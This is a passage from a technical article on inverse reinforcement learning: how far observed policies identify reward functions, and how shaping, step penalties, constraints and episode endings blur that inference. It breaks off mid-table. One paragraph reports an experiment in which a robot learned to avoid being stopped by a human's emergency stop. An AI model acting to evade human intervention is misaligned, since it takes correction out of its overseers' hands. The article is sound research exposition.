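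where c is zero for the best actions and can be any positive number for the rest. The analyst still has one free number per state, and now also has one for each inferior action. In the two rooms that makes four free numbers for four unknown rewards. The policy supplies no equations at all, only the condition that waiting must cost something. A designer who pays 1 for leaving B gets the same optimal policy as one who pays nothing for leaving, charges 1,000 for waiting in A and charges 0.01 for waiting in B.

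Even this result assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. If it breaks ties by a fixed rule, the actions it never takes might be just as good as the ones it does, so a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the analyst then can't recover even the full set of optimal policies.

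### Why some mistakes are informative

An imperfect agent reveals more about its reward function than a perfect one. A perfect agent avoids an action that reduces its expected return by 0.001 just as reliably as one that reduces it by 1,000. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10 takes the first action 99 per cent as often as the best action, and practically never takes the second. How often it makes each mistake depends on how much the mistake reduces its return, so an analyst can work back from the frequency to the size of the reduction.

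Randomness doesn't reveal the size of a penalty if the penalty has no effect on how often the agent incurs it. Many reinforcement-learning agents follow an ε-greedy rule, picking an action uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise taking the best one. With ε = 0.2, such an agent waits 10 per cent of the time in each room, whether the penalty for waiting is 0.1 or 1,000.

Skalse and colleagues prove that anything one can compute from an object is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the object itself. If the agent splits ties evenly, one can compute an ε-greedy policy from ε and the list of best actions in each state. One can also recover that list from the policy, since the best actions are the ones the agent takes most often. The policy and the list are therefore equally ambiguous, so an ε-greedy policy identifies the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations, exactly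 as an optimal policy does.

### When β is unknown

The results for noisy agents assume that the analyst knows β. If β is unknown, the analyst also cannot determine the overall scale of the reward, as the first section showed.

Skalse and Abate show that an analyst who assumes the wrong β still recovers the reward up to a positive factor and the usual shaping and S′-redistribution. In the two rooms, an analyst who takes β to be 5 when it is 10 infers that the Boltzmann-rational agent's penalty for waiting is 0.18 in A and 0.2 in B. Both penalties are twice their true size, but their ratio is correct.

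Skalse and Abate also give a short argument that a policy that varies continuously with the reward must depend on the reward's scale. If multiplying the reward by a positive number never changed the policy, the policy would stay the same as the reward shrank towards zero, so by continuity it would equal the policy for a reward of zero. This would hold for any starting reward, so every reward would produce the same policy.

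The table summarises what each kind of policy identifies. In every row, S′-redistribution adds further ambiguity when rewards depend on the next state.

| Policy | What the analyst recovers | What stays free | Free numbers in the two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised, β known | the size of every advantage | one number per state | 2 of 4 |
| Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised, β unknown | the ratios between advantages | one number per state, and the overall scale | 3 of 4 |
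| Optimal or ε-greedy | which actions are best | one number per state, and the cost of every inferior action | 4 of 4, with every such cost above zero |

(For an entropy-regularised agent, "advantage" here means λ log π, which includes the randomness bonus.)

### Places the agent does not go

So far the analyst has known the policy in every state. In practice, analysts usually watch episodes, which contain information about the policy only in the states the agent visits.

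Skalse and colleagues show that this makes little difference for agents that take every action sometimes. A Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised agent eventually visits every reachable state. The analyst loses only information about rewards in unreachable states, such as a sealed room, and those rewards have no effect on behaviour in that environment.

An optimal agent's behaviour leaves more of its reward function undetermined. Suppose room B has a hatch down to a cellar, from which the agent can climb back up, and the agent never opens it. The rewards in the cellar could be almost anything, as long as opening the hatch is worth less than leaving B, which is worth 1. If opening the hatch carries no reward of its own, being in the cellar must be worth less than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If opening it carries a penalty of 1,000, the cellar could be worth up to about 1,112. Skalse and colleagues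 describe this as the one constraint on unvisited states, that the reward for entering them may have to "compensate" for the rewards inside.

An ε-greedy agent would eventually enter the cellar by mistake. Its mistakes carry no information about penalties, but they take it to places where the analyst can see which action it prefers.

### What the policy does determine

Despite the ambiguity, if the environment is deterministic and a noisy agent's β is known, the analyst can recover the exact difference in return between two paths with the same start, end and number of steps. Shaping changes the return of an n-step path from s₀ to s_n by γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀), as the telescoping sum in the previous section showed, so it changes both returns by the same amount. The difference between them is therefore the same under every reward that fits the policy.

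In the two rooms, an agent can take three steps from A to the exit by waiting in A and then going twice, or by going to B, waiting there and then leaving. Both paths return 0.81 under the task reward and under the shaped reward with Φ(B) = 0.5, and −0.09 under the reward with Φ = V\*. If the designer adds a genuine penalty of 0.05 for waiting in B, the second path returns 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 less than the first under every reward that fits the new policy. The analyst can tell whether waiting in one room is worse than waiting in the other, but not what either path returns.

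Potential shaping doesn't change the difference in return between whole episodes from the same start, even when they differ in length, because every episode ends in a terminal state, where the potential is zero. In a deterministic environment, these differences contain everything that can be recovered about the reward. If a change of reward preserves the differences between all complete paths from each state, it adds the same total to every path from that state, and the previous section showed that such a change must be potential shaping.

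The result is weaker when outcomes depend on chance. When the door sometimes sticks, S′-redistribution can move reward between successful and failed attempts, so the return of a single lucky episode is no longer fixed. The analyst can still compare expected returns from the same starting state.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same policy ordering (the ranking of all policies by expected discounted reward) if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling.

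One direction follows from what came before. The other relies on a policy's score being a weighted sum of rewards, where the weight on each step is the average discounted number of times the policy takes it. If two such sums rank every policy the same way, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The multiple comes from scaling the reward. The constant comes from a change of reward that adds the same amount to every policy's score, and only combinations of shaping and S′-redistribution do this.

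An analyst who watches a noisy agent recovers the complete ranking of policies, including policies the agent would never follow. If β is known, the analyst also recovers the gaps between the policies' scores. For example, under all three rewards in this section's first table, an agent that goes straight from A to the exit earns 0.9 more than one that waits in A forever.

An optimal agent's behaviour doesn't reveal how its reward function ranks all policies, except in trivial cases such as a single state with two actions. Suppose one designer sets a penalty of 1 for waiting in state A and 0.01 for waiting in state B, and another swaps the two penalties. Both get an agent that always goes instead of waiting. But for an agent that starts in A, the first designer would rather it got stuck in B than in A, and the second would prefer the reverse.

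### Whether the ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate call the ambiguity about the reward behind a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised policy "unproblematic". Any reward that fits such a policy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so it can safely replace the true reward for training or judging another agent. They say this holds only if the observed agent follows the assumed behavioural model and the new agent acts in the same environment with the same discount factor.

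They are right under those conditions, and the ambiguity is even convenient for some analysts. Someone who wants to know which outcomes the total reward favours does not need to identify a harmless training aid, and the policy ordering does not reflect it.

An analyst who wants to identify the shaping itself is in a much worse position, because Skalse and Abate treat the task reward as interchangeable with the same reward plus any potential-based shaping term.

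An analyst could easily miss this because reward-recovery software usually returns a single reward. To do so, it has to choose a v by a rule that doesn't come from the agent's behaviour. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares rule in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* and make clear that it selects one of the compatible rewards without showing that the others are wrong. If a recovered reward seems to contain a bonus for approaching the goal, the bonus may come from the rule rather than the designer.

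Shaping terms that are not potential-based affect a noisy agent's policy, as the 0.05 penalty for waiting in B did, but only through the total reward.

An analyst can also use the observed policy to test a claim that the agent was trained on a particular reward function, by computing the policy that function implies and comparing the two policies. A wrong reward function passes only if it differs from the true one by shaping and S′-redistribution, or also by scale if β is unknown.

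### Continuous states and limited data

The theorems so far cover finite sets of states and actions, but a driving agent has a continuous range of positions and speeds. Recent work shows that the ambiguity keeps the same form in continuous settings. Belomestny and colleagues prove that for continuous states and a finite set of actions, the rewards compatible with an entropy-regularised policy are again λ log π(a | s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s), where v is now a free function instead of a set of free numbers. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) also allows continuous actions, in tasks with a fixed number of steps, and shows that the agent's episodes identify the reward up to potential shaping and changes that affect only events of probability zero.

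Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider an analyst who knows the possible reward terms but not their weights, much like someone who can guess what a designer might have included. They show that two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when the resulting rewards differ only by potential shaping, again ignoring events of probability zero.

Suppose the analyst observes the Boltzmann-rational agent in the two rooms and knows that its reward consists of w₁ for leaving B and a penalty of w₂ for waiting in B. The advantage of waiting is −0.09w₁ in A and −0.1w₁ − w₂ in B. If the observed values are −0.09 and −0.15, the analyst can solve for w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.05. Adding a progress bonus with an unknown weight w₃ to the reward changes neither equation, so the analyst still recovers w₁ and w₂ but learns nothing about w₃.

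With limited data, the analyst can only estimate the reward weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, given enough demonstrations, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of episodes, so quadrupling the episodes halves the typical error. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate, apart from logarithmic factors, when the environment is deterministic and the true reward is among those the analyst considers.

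The measure of error gives more importance to terms that affect the agent's choices more. A potential shaping term has no advantage in any state, so its importance is zero and no amount of data can determine its weight. The theorem therefore either assumes that no combination of the listed terms is a shaping term, or treats weights that differ only by shaping as equal.

Belomestny and colleagues analyse a different procedure, which estimates the policy from one long run of behaviour and then calculates a reward from that estimate. They bound how much errors in the estimated policy affect the calculated reward, but the procedure still aims to recover only the reward that their least-squares rule selects from those that fit the policy.

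Even with only two rooms, comparing the advantages of waiting takes a lot of data. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent waits in B with probability p. After N visits, the estimated advantage of waiting there has a standard error of roughly 1/(β√(Np(1 − p))). With β = 10 and p = 0.27, the standard error is 0.023 after 100 visits, which is small enough to show that the advantage is about −0.1. Distinguishing an advantage of −0.1 in B from −0.09 in A takes about 4,000 visits to each room.

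Large penalties are much harder to measure, because the agent so rarely incurs them. At β = 10, it takes an action with an advantage of −1 about once for every 22,000 times it takes the best action, and one with an advantage of −2 about once for every 485 million. The analyst can still tell a penalty of 2 from a penalty of 200 in theory, but in any realistic set of observations the agent never takes the penalised action.

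## Penalties, constraints and rules for ending an episode

Many terms that designers add to a reward function change the trained agent's behaviour. A penalty for every step makes it hurry, and a penalty for entering a dangerous area makes it go around. An analyst can see these effects but can't always tell which term caused them, because different terms can have exactly the same effect.

### A charge for every step

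Designers often subtract a small constant c from the reward at every step, including the last, so that the agent doesn't dawdle. Compare this with potential shaping that sets Φ = c/(1 − γ) in every ordinary state and, as the theorem requires, zero in terminal states. A step between two ordinary states then earns

γc/(1 − γ) − c/(1 − γ) = −c

which is exactly the charge. The step into a terminal state earns −c/(1 − γ), although the designer takes only c there. The difference is

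−c − (−c/(1 − γ)) = cγ/(1 − γ)

A charge of c per step equals a potential shaping term plus a bonus of cγ/(1 − γ) for reaching any terminal state, and only the bonus affects behaviour.

In the two-room example, where γ = 0.9, the bonus is nine times the penalty. A penalty of 0.1 therefore looks the same as having no penalty and raising the reward for leaving B from 1 to 1.9.

| Room | Action | Prize 1, charge 0.1 per step | Prize 1.9, no charge | Advantage under both |
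|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | go | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| A | wait | −0.1 | 0 | −0.171 |
| B | go | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 |
| B | wait | −0.1 | 0 | −0.19 |

At β = 10, a Boltzmann-rational agent trained on either reward waits 15 per cent of the time in A and 13 per cent in B, compared with 29 and 27 per cent under the original reward. An agent with β = 19 trained on the original reward behaves the same way, because 19 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.19. An analyst who doesn't know β therefore has three possible explanations for an agent that waits less: a time penalty, a bigger prize, or an agent that makes fewer mistakes. Learning β would rule out the third but wouldn't distinguish between the first two.

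The size of the equivalent bonus depends heavily on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.99 the bonus is 99 times the charge, and at γ = 1 the equivalence no longer holds. Without discounting, each wait in either room lowers the agent's return by exactly c, and the prize is worth the same whenever it arrives. An analyst who knows β can then calculate c from how often the agent waits, but learns nothing about the size of the prize.

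With discounting, a second exit can help. Suppose the agent stands one step from an exit that pays 0.5 and five steps from an exit that pays 1. The two routes return

near exit: 0.5 − c

far exit: 0.9⁴ − c(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴) = 0.656 − 4.095c

With no penalty, the far exit is better by 0.156. A penalty of c reduces that lead by 3.095c, so the near exit becomes better once c exceeds about 0.05. A perfectly optimal agent's choice therefore shows only whether c is above or below about 0.05, and penalties of 0.06 and 6 lead to the same choice. If the exits are at the two ends of a corridor, the agent's choice one place further in changes at about 0.18, so the complete policy narrows c to one of three ranges.

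The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent with known β reveals the size of the lead, 0.156 − 3.095c. But the analyst can solve for c only if the exit rewards are already known, because rewards of 0.5 + 9c and 1 + 9c with no step penalty would produce the same behaviour.

### When a fine falls due

Some hazards are places the agent can pass through, such as an icy stretch of road. Suppose the designer penalises the agent by p for every step that ends on the ice, then adds potential shaping with Φ = p/γ on the ice and zero elsewhere. For a step onto the ice, shaping adds γ × p/γ = p, which cancels the penalty. For a step off the ice, it subtracts p/γ. For a step from ice to ice, the penalty and both shaping terms sum to −p + p − p/γ = −p/γ. The new reward therefore penalises the agent by p/γ for every step that starts on the ice.

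A penalty of p for driving onto the ice therefore produces the same trained agent as a penalty of p/γ for driving off it. The factor 1/γ compensates for the penalty coming one step later. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.9 on arrival is equivalent to a penalty of 1 on departure. Other potentials split the penalty between arrival and departure, or reward the agent for driving onto the ice and penalize it more for driving off.

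If the agent is noisy and β is known, its policy determines the difference in discounted return between crossing the ice and going round. It doesn't show whether the designer objected to getting onto the ice or to coming off it. This matters if somebody reuses the recovered reward under different rules. For example, if the episode ended as soon as the car touched the ice, a penalty for getting onto the ice would still apply, but a penalty for coming off it never would.

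A penalty for a crash that ends the episode can't move to a later step in this way, because there is no later step, but it can move to an earlier one. If a skidding car is certain to crash on the next step, a penalty of p for the crash has the same effect as a penalty of γp for starting to skid.

### A limit or a price

A designer can limit an activity instead of penalising it, for example by training the agent to maximise reward while keeping its time on the ice within a set limit. Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimising under limits, show why the resulting behaviour can look just like behaviour trained with a penalty.

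Let J(π) be the score of policy π, including any randomness bonus, and let D(π) be the expected discounted amount of the limited activity. The designer wants the highest J(π) for which D(π) ≤ b. Define

L(π, ξ) = J(π) + ξ(b − D(π))

where ξ ≥ 0 is a price per unit of the activity. For a fixed price, ξb is a constant, so the policy that maximises L is simply the best policy under an ordinary reward with a fine of ξ per unit. As the price rises, the agent does less of the activity. Suppose that at some price ξ\* the best policy π\* uses exactly the permitted amount b. Any other policy π within the limit has D(π) ≤ b, and so

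J(π) ≤ L(π, ξ\*) ≤ L(π\*, ξ\*) = J(π\*)

The policy that is best at this price is therefore also the best policy within the limit.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a penalty with the same effect as the limits always exists for an entropy-regularised agent, provided that some policy that takes every action meets the limits. In one of their examples, an agent with β = 1 repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. Without a limit, it picks the second action 88 per cent of the time. If the designer limits that action to 75 per cent, the agent picks it exactly that often. Removing the limit and cutting the action's reward from 2 to 1.10 has the same effect, so the penalty is 0.90.

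An analyst who didn't know about the limit would recover the 1.10 and conclude that the second action was worth little more than half its true reward. Knowing about the limit, the analyst could say only that the reward is at least 1.10, because the limit holds the agent at 75 per cent however attractive the action becomes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this ambiguity arises whenever a limit is holding an agent back. The analyst can then add any positive multiple of the limited activity to the reward, as well as potential shaping, and still fit the behaviour. If the agent would have stayed well below the limit anyway, the limit does not affect the policy.

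An analyst is more likely to spot a limit if the agent is perfectly optimal. In another of their examples, the rewards are 0 and 1, the limit is again 75 per cent, and there is no randomness bonus. The best permitted policy picks the second action exactly 75 per cent of the time. The corresponding penalty is 1, which makes both actions worth nothing, so every policy is optimal, including those that break the limit. No penalty makes the 75 per cent mixture the only best policy, so an optimal agent that keeps to such a mixture has probably been trained under a limit.

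Agents with limits and agents with penalties also respond differently when conditions change. If the reward for the second action in the first example rises from 2 to 3, the agent with the limit still picks that action 75 per cent of the time, while the agent with the 0.90 penalty picks it 89 per cent of the time.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the consequences on a grid of 36 cells with two restricted zones. They recovered rewards from an agent's exact behaviour under the limits, then used those rewards to train new agents without any limits. When they modelled the limits and allowed rewards only in the 20 cells around the edge, the new agent performed essentially as well as the true optimum. When they modelled the limits but allowed rewards in all 36 cells, it fell short by 0.002 per step. When they ignored the limits, the shortfall was 0.29 or 0.59 per step, in a grid where the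 best cells give a reward of 0.5. They also proved that a recovered reward is guaranteed to work in all slightly different environments and under all limits only if it matches the true reward up to a constant.

Penalties also have to be the right size. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares several methods on realistic highway driving. The method that turned inferred constraints into penalties broke them least often but drove much worse, as one would expect if the penalties were too high.

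### Inferring what is forbidden

An analyst who knows the task reward can look for constraints in what the agent would be expected to do but didn't. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a statistical method. They assume an agent takes each path with a probability proportional to exp(β × return). A constraint removes some paths and shares their probability among the rest. The best explanation is the constraint that removes the most probability without ruling out anything the agent did.

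For example, suppose two routes are equally good and an agent takes the left one on all ten of its trips. The chance of this is 1 in 1,024 if neither route is banned, but it is certain if the right-hand route is banned. If the right-hand route were so poor that an unrestricted agent would take it only once in a hundred trips, ten trips without it would be only about 1.1 times as likely with a ban as without one.

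Scobee and Sastry consider only bans on single states, actions or features of the environment. Without this limit, the method would forbid everything the agent didn't do, since that makes the observed behaviour as likely as possible. They add bans one at a time and stop when the next one barely improves the fit. At each stage, the bans chosen so far remove at least 63 per cent of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

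In a test on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, Scobee and Sastry's method found a forbidden feature, action and state. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because the goal lay to the right and agents would rarely have made that move anyway. Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor. They learned the task reward from people crossing the same space when the obstacle was absent. The method detected the obstacle but also marked three clear squares as forbidden.

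*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the approach to environments where outcomes depend on chance, and *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends it to larger problems.

In the most recent work, *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) argue more directly that if an expert acts optimally within some constraint, any alternative that would have earned more must break the constraint somewhere, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it. Their method learns a model of the environment from the demonstrations, tries small variations on the expert's actions in that model, and treats those that would have earned more as probable violations.

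They also tested a simpler case, in which the analyst knows everything about the constraint's form except one number. From a single demonstration for each of four simulated robots, they recovered limits of 64 (true value 64), −2.98 (true value −3), 0.048 (true value 0.04) and −2.05 (true value −3). In four mazes with forbidden regions of unknown shape, the main method's inferred regions overlapped the true ones by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The best earlier method scored 0.43, even though it also had data from agents that might have broken the constraint.

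From this argument, the analyst can conclude that a higher-reward alternative breaks the constraint at some point, but not at which point. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that even perfect data can't identify that point. A driver who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which hitting it is inevitable, such as heading straight for it at high speed from a metre away. Conversely, a driver who avoids all of those states never hits the tree. Banning the collision and banning every state that makes it inevitable therefore permit the same policies, and the analyst can't tell which ban the designer intended. The fine for skidding was ambiguous for the same reason.

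Qadri and colleagues confirmed this with simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle. The inferred forbidden region nearly matched the obstacle for an agile car, but was larger for a car with weaker steering and speed control because that car had to react sooner. Imposing the larger region on the agile car would keep it needlessly far from the obstacle.

Demonstrations from several tasks help because each task gives the agent a reason to go to different places. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) uses them to find a constraint that all the tasks share. But they don't remove the ambiguity about doomed states. Qadri and colleagues found that ambiguity while using the same method.

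Most of these methods require a known task reward. If the analyst has to infer the reward as well, they can easily mistake a constraint for a preference. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travel behaviour, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a flexible reward can absorb the effect of unavailable options. For instance, drivers who never use a closed road may seem to dislike it.

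One way around this is to find safe policies without identifying the constraint. If two policies each keep some average quantity within a limit, choosing between them at random does too. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) uses this fact to build a set of policies that are guaranteed to be safe, even when none of the rewards are known. It also proves that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can't offer the same guarantee. The set may leave out many other safe policies, so it doesn't show what limit the designer chose.

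### Penalties the agent never incurs

A successful penalty is hard to measure because the agent avoids it. Suppose room A has a window that leads straight to the exit. Climbing through it earns the prize of 1 a step sooner than taking the door to B, but the designer fines the agent p for breaking the glass. The window is then worth 1 − p and the door 0.9, so an optimal agent uses the door whenever p is above 0.1. An analyst who sees the agent use the door can infer that p is more than 0.1 but can't put an upper limit on it.

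The lower bound on the fine depends on what the agent gave up. If the window also led to a reward of 50 and the agent still used the door, the fine would have to be more than 50.1.

In theory, a noisy agent with known β would reveal the exact fine, but it almost never incurs a large one, as the previous section showed. If the analyst watches a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10 make 1,000 visits to room A without using the window, they can be 95 per cent confident that the fine is at least 0.65. A million such visits would raise that bound only to 1.34, because each tenfold increase in data adds 0.23. A large fine is therefore hard to tell from an outright ban.

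Some kinds of randomness bonus make this a problem even with unlimited data. Unlike the entropy bonus, which makes the agent take every action sometimes, they let it drop an action completely. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the reward for such an action can fall by any amount without changing the policy. In their example, two actions have rewards of 0 and 2, and the agent's objective subtracts half the sum of its squared action probabilities in place of adding an entropy bonus. The agent always picks the second action, as it would for any reward gap of 1 or more.

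### How the end of an episode affects behaviour

A rule for ending the episode can act as a penalty even if the designer assigns no numerical penalty to it. The agent earns nothing after the end, so stopping lowers its total reward if it would otherwise have collected positive rewards, and raises it if it would have collected negative ones.

*ReBound* (2026), a paper on training fast driving agents, explains how a common learning method values a step that causes a collision and ends the episode. The step's value is its immediate reward, with nothing added for later states. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a car that could earn 1 per step forever would lose 99 in discounted reward by colliding, even if the reward function has no term for collisions.

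The time-penalty calculation also applies here, with the sign reversed. A bonus of b per step is equivalent to potential shaping plus a penalty of bγ/(1 − γ) each time an episode ends. That is why an extra 0.2 per step kept the agent in the two rooms inside forever. Any bonus above about 0.11 would have the same effect.

A per-step penalty can make an agent choose an ending that the designer meant as a punishment. Suppose an agent stands at the edge of a cliff, 20 steps from a goal with a reward of 1. Stepping off ends the episode with a penalty of 2, and the designer subtracts 0.3 per step to encourage speed. At γ = 0.9, walking to the goal returns about −2.5 and stepping off the cliff returns −2.3, so the agent steps off. The per-step penalty acts as a bonus of 2.7 for any ending, which turns the penalty of 2 into a net reward of 0.7.

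The sign of the average reward is only a rough guide to whether an agent will seek or avoid the end of an episode. Without discounting, the better test is whether it can find a loop with a positive total reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the effect of using estimates of an agent's optimal advantages as rewards. True optimal advantages are never positive, so no loop can have a positive total, but a small estimation error can make a loop's total positive. In the two rooms, if an analyst estimated the advantage of waiting in B as 0.01 instead of −0.1, an agent retrained on that estimate would never leave. Over 1,080 runs, the best loop's total and whether the truly optimal policy ends the episode together predicted well when using advantages as rewards helped or hurt performance.

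The problem became well known through imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert. In one popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning, a second network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. It gives each step a score D between 0 and 1, with higher scores for steps that look like the expert's. Some versions set the agent's reward to −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and others set it to log D, which is always negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that this choice determines whether the agent tries to prolong its episodes or cut them short.

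They give an example with two states and a goal, in which the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. With the positive reward, the first step earns about 0.30, the second about 0.48, and a step back to the first state almost nothing. At γ = 0.99 the expert's path returns 0.77, but an agent that steps back once and repeats the first step before going to the goal gets 1.06. For the expert's path to return more, the first step would have to earn no more than about 2 per cent of what the second does.

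Kostrikov and colleagues then ran the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They used an untrained discriminator that scored every step 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward whatever it did and had no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because it could collect more reward only by staying upright. The positive reward failed completely with a simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations.

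They solved this by imagining that the agent enters an extra state after each episode and stays there forever, and by letting the discriminator learn a reward for that state instead of fixing it at zero. Ending the episode then becomes attractive if the expert's episodes end the same way. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned both tasks.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that this solution requires users to modify every environment to include the extra state. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), it also fails on tasks that can end in several ways, only some of which count as success. That paper proposes rewards that favour neither survival nor termination. *LS-IQ* (2023) corrects the same zero-value assumption in IQ-Learn, another imitation method, by calculating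 the value of the extra state directly.

The difficulty also arises outside imitation. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that most reinforcement learning software sets the value after an episode ends to zero, which is too low if rewards are always positive and too high if they are always negative. It proposes setting that value deliberately low, so that a badly designed reward can't make the agent try to end the episode early.

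A robotics experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) isolates the effect of ending an episode. A human expert could press an emergency stop, which ended the episode, and the researchers set the reward used in this stage of training to zero everywhere. The robot still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate at the task collapsed. An analyst watching it would probably infer a large penalty for interventions, although the reward contained none. To fix this, the researchers still ended the episode at the same moment but had the learning algorithm count the estimated value of the next state, as if the robot could have continued.

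## Extra observations that narrow the set of possible rewards

A noisy agent's policy leaves one number per state undetermined, because potential shaping can raise or lower the value of any state without changing the agent's choices. To identify a single reward function, an analyst has to fix those numbers some other way, perhaps by watching a second agent in different conditions, assuming that the reward has a simple form, or obtaining the value estimates the agent learned in training.

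Each of these observations can identify a unique reward, but that reward may be either the total reward, including the shaping, or the task reward alone, which contains no information about the shaping.

### Two agents with one reward

Suppose a designer trains two entropy-regularised agents on the same expected reward r(s, a), but with different transition probabilities, different discount factors, or both. Each policy fits a family of rewards with its own free function of the state, v₁ or v₂. The true reward belongs to both families, so for every state and action

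λ log π₁(a | s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] + v₁(s) = λ log π₂(a | s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] + v₂(s)

Here E₁ and E₂ average over the next states in the two environments. The analyst knows everything in this equation except v₁ and v₂. With n states and k actions, that makes nk equations for 2n unknowns. (For Boltzmann-rational agents, the same equations hold with Adv\* in place of λ log π.)

If two different rewards both fit, their value functions differ by some w₁ in the first environment and w₂ in the second, and subtracting one set of equations from the other gives

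w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s′)] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s′)]

Each side equals the difference between the two rewards. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if this equation can hold only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. A constant w₁ = c changes the reward by (1 − γ₁)c everywhere. So for a value-distinguishing pair, either no reward fits both agents or exactly one does, up to a constant added everywhere (their Theorem 2). A terminal state with zero reward fixes the constant as well.

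The definition is awkward to check directly, so Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a test that a computer can run, in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The coefficients of v₁ and v₂ form a matrix with nk rows and 2n columns. The analyst can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix's rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is 2n − 1. The rank can never be 2n, because constants always solve the equation.

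When only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. The analyst takes the next-state probabilities for one action, subtracts those for each other action, and stacks the results into a matrix, which must have rank n − 1. In the two rooms, with the exit as a third state, choosing "go" over "wait" moves the agent from A to B or from B to the exit. These two shifts are linearly independent, so the rank is 2, as required.

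Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 2 × 18 − 1 = 35 in every one. On a grid of 100 squares, they recovered the reward up to a constant from two agents whose moves went astray with different probabilities. They did the same with two agents that had the same dynamics but different discount factors.

Passing the rank test doesn't guarantee a good estimate from real data. Cao and colleagues note that the equations may have a unique solution but be so close to degenerate that small errors in the policies cause large errors in the reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two states. The agent's actions have no effect in one environment, and a single action has a very slight effect in the other. The pair passes the test however slight that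 effect is, but both agents are approximately optimal under a wrong reward, and an agent trained on that reward in a new environment performs poorly.

### The same numbers at a new discount factor

The theorem assumes that both agents face the same reward. If the total reward contains potential shaping, whether this assumption holds depends on how the designer wrote the code.

Take the two rooms with the potential Φ(B) = 0.5, and write g for the total reward for going and w for the total reward for waiting. An agent that leaves B at once gets g_B, and one that waits a step first gets w_B + γg_B. Going from A is worth g_A + γg_B. So if going is the best action in both rooms, the advantages of waiting are

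in B: w_B − (1 − γ)g_B

in A: w_A − (1 − γ)(g_A + γg_B)

At γ = 0.9 these are −0.1 and −0.09, with or without the shaping.

Now suppose the designer trains a second agent at γ = 0.5 but keeps the four shaped rewards from the first: 0.45 for going from A to B, 0.5 for leaving B, −0.05 for waiting in B and 0 for waiting in A. The advantage of waiting in B becomes −0.05 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.3. The analyst, who sees both agents and knows β, has two equations for room B:

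w_B − 0.1g_B = −0.1

w_B − 0.5g_B = −0.3

Subtracting gives 0.4g_B = 0.2, so g_B = 0.5 and w_B = −0.05. In the same way, the two advantages in A, −0.09 and −0.35, give g_A = 0.45 and w_A = 0. The analyst has recovered the total reward exactly, including the shaping terms.

This works because a shaping term is only invisible at the discount factor in its own formula. For the second agent,

0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.4Φ(s′)

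The part in brackets is proper potential shaping at γ = 0.5 and has no effect on the policy, but the remainder affects it by giving the agent 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for every step that ends in B.

A careful designer would recompute the shaping term for the second agent, as the original theorem requires. Going from A to B then earns 0.25, waiting in B earns −0.25, and the other two rewards stay the same. The second agent's advantages become −0.5 in B and −0.25 in A, the same as the task reward alone would produce. When the analyst solves the equations, the result is a reward of 1 for leaving B and 0 for everything else, which neither agent was trained on.

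| | Same shaped numbers for both agents | Shaping recomputed for each γ |
|---|---|---|
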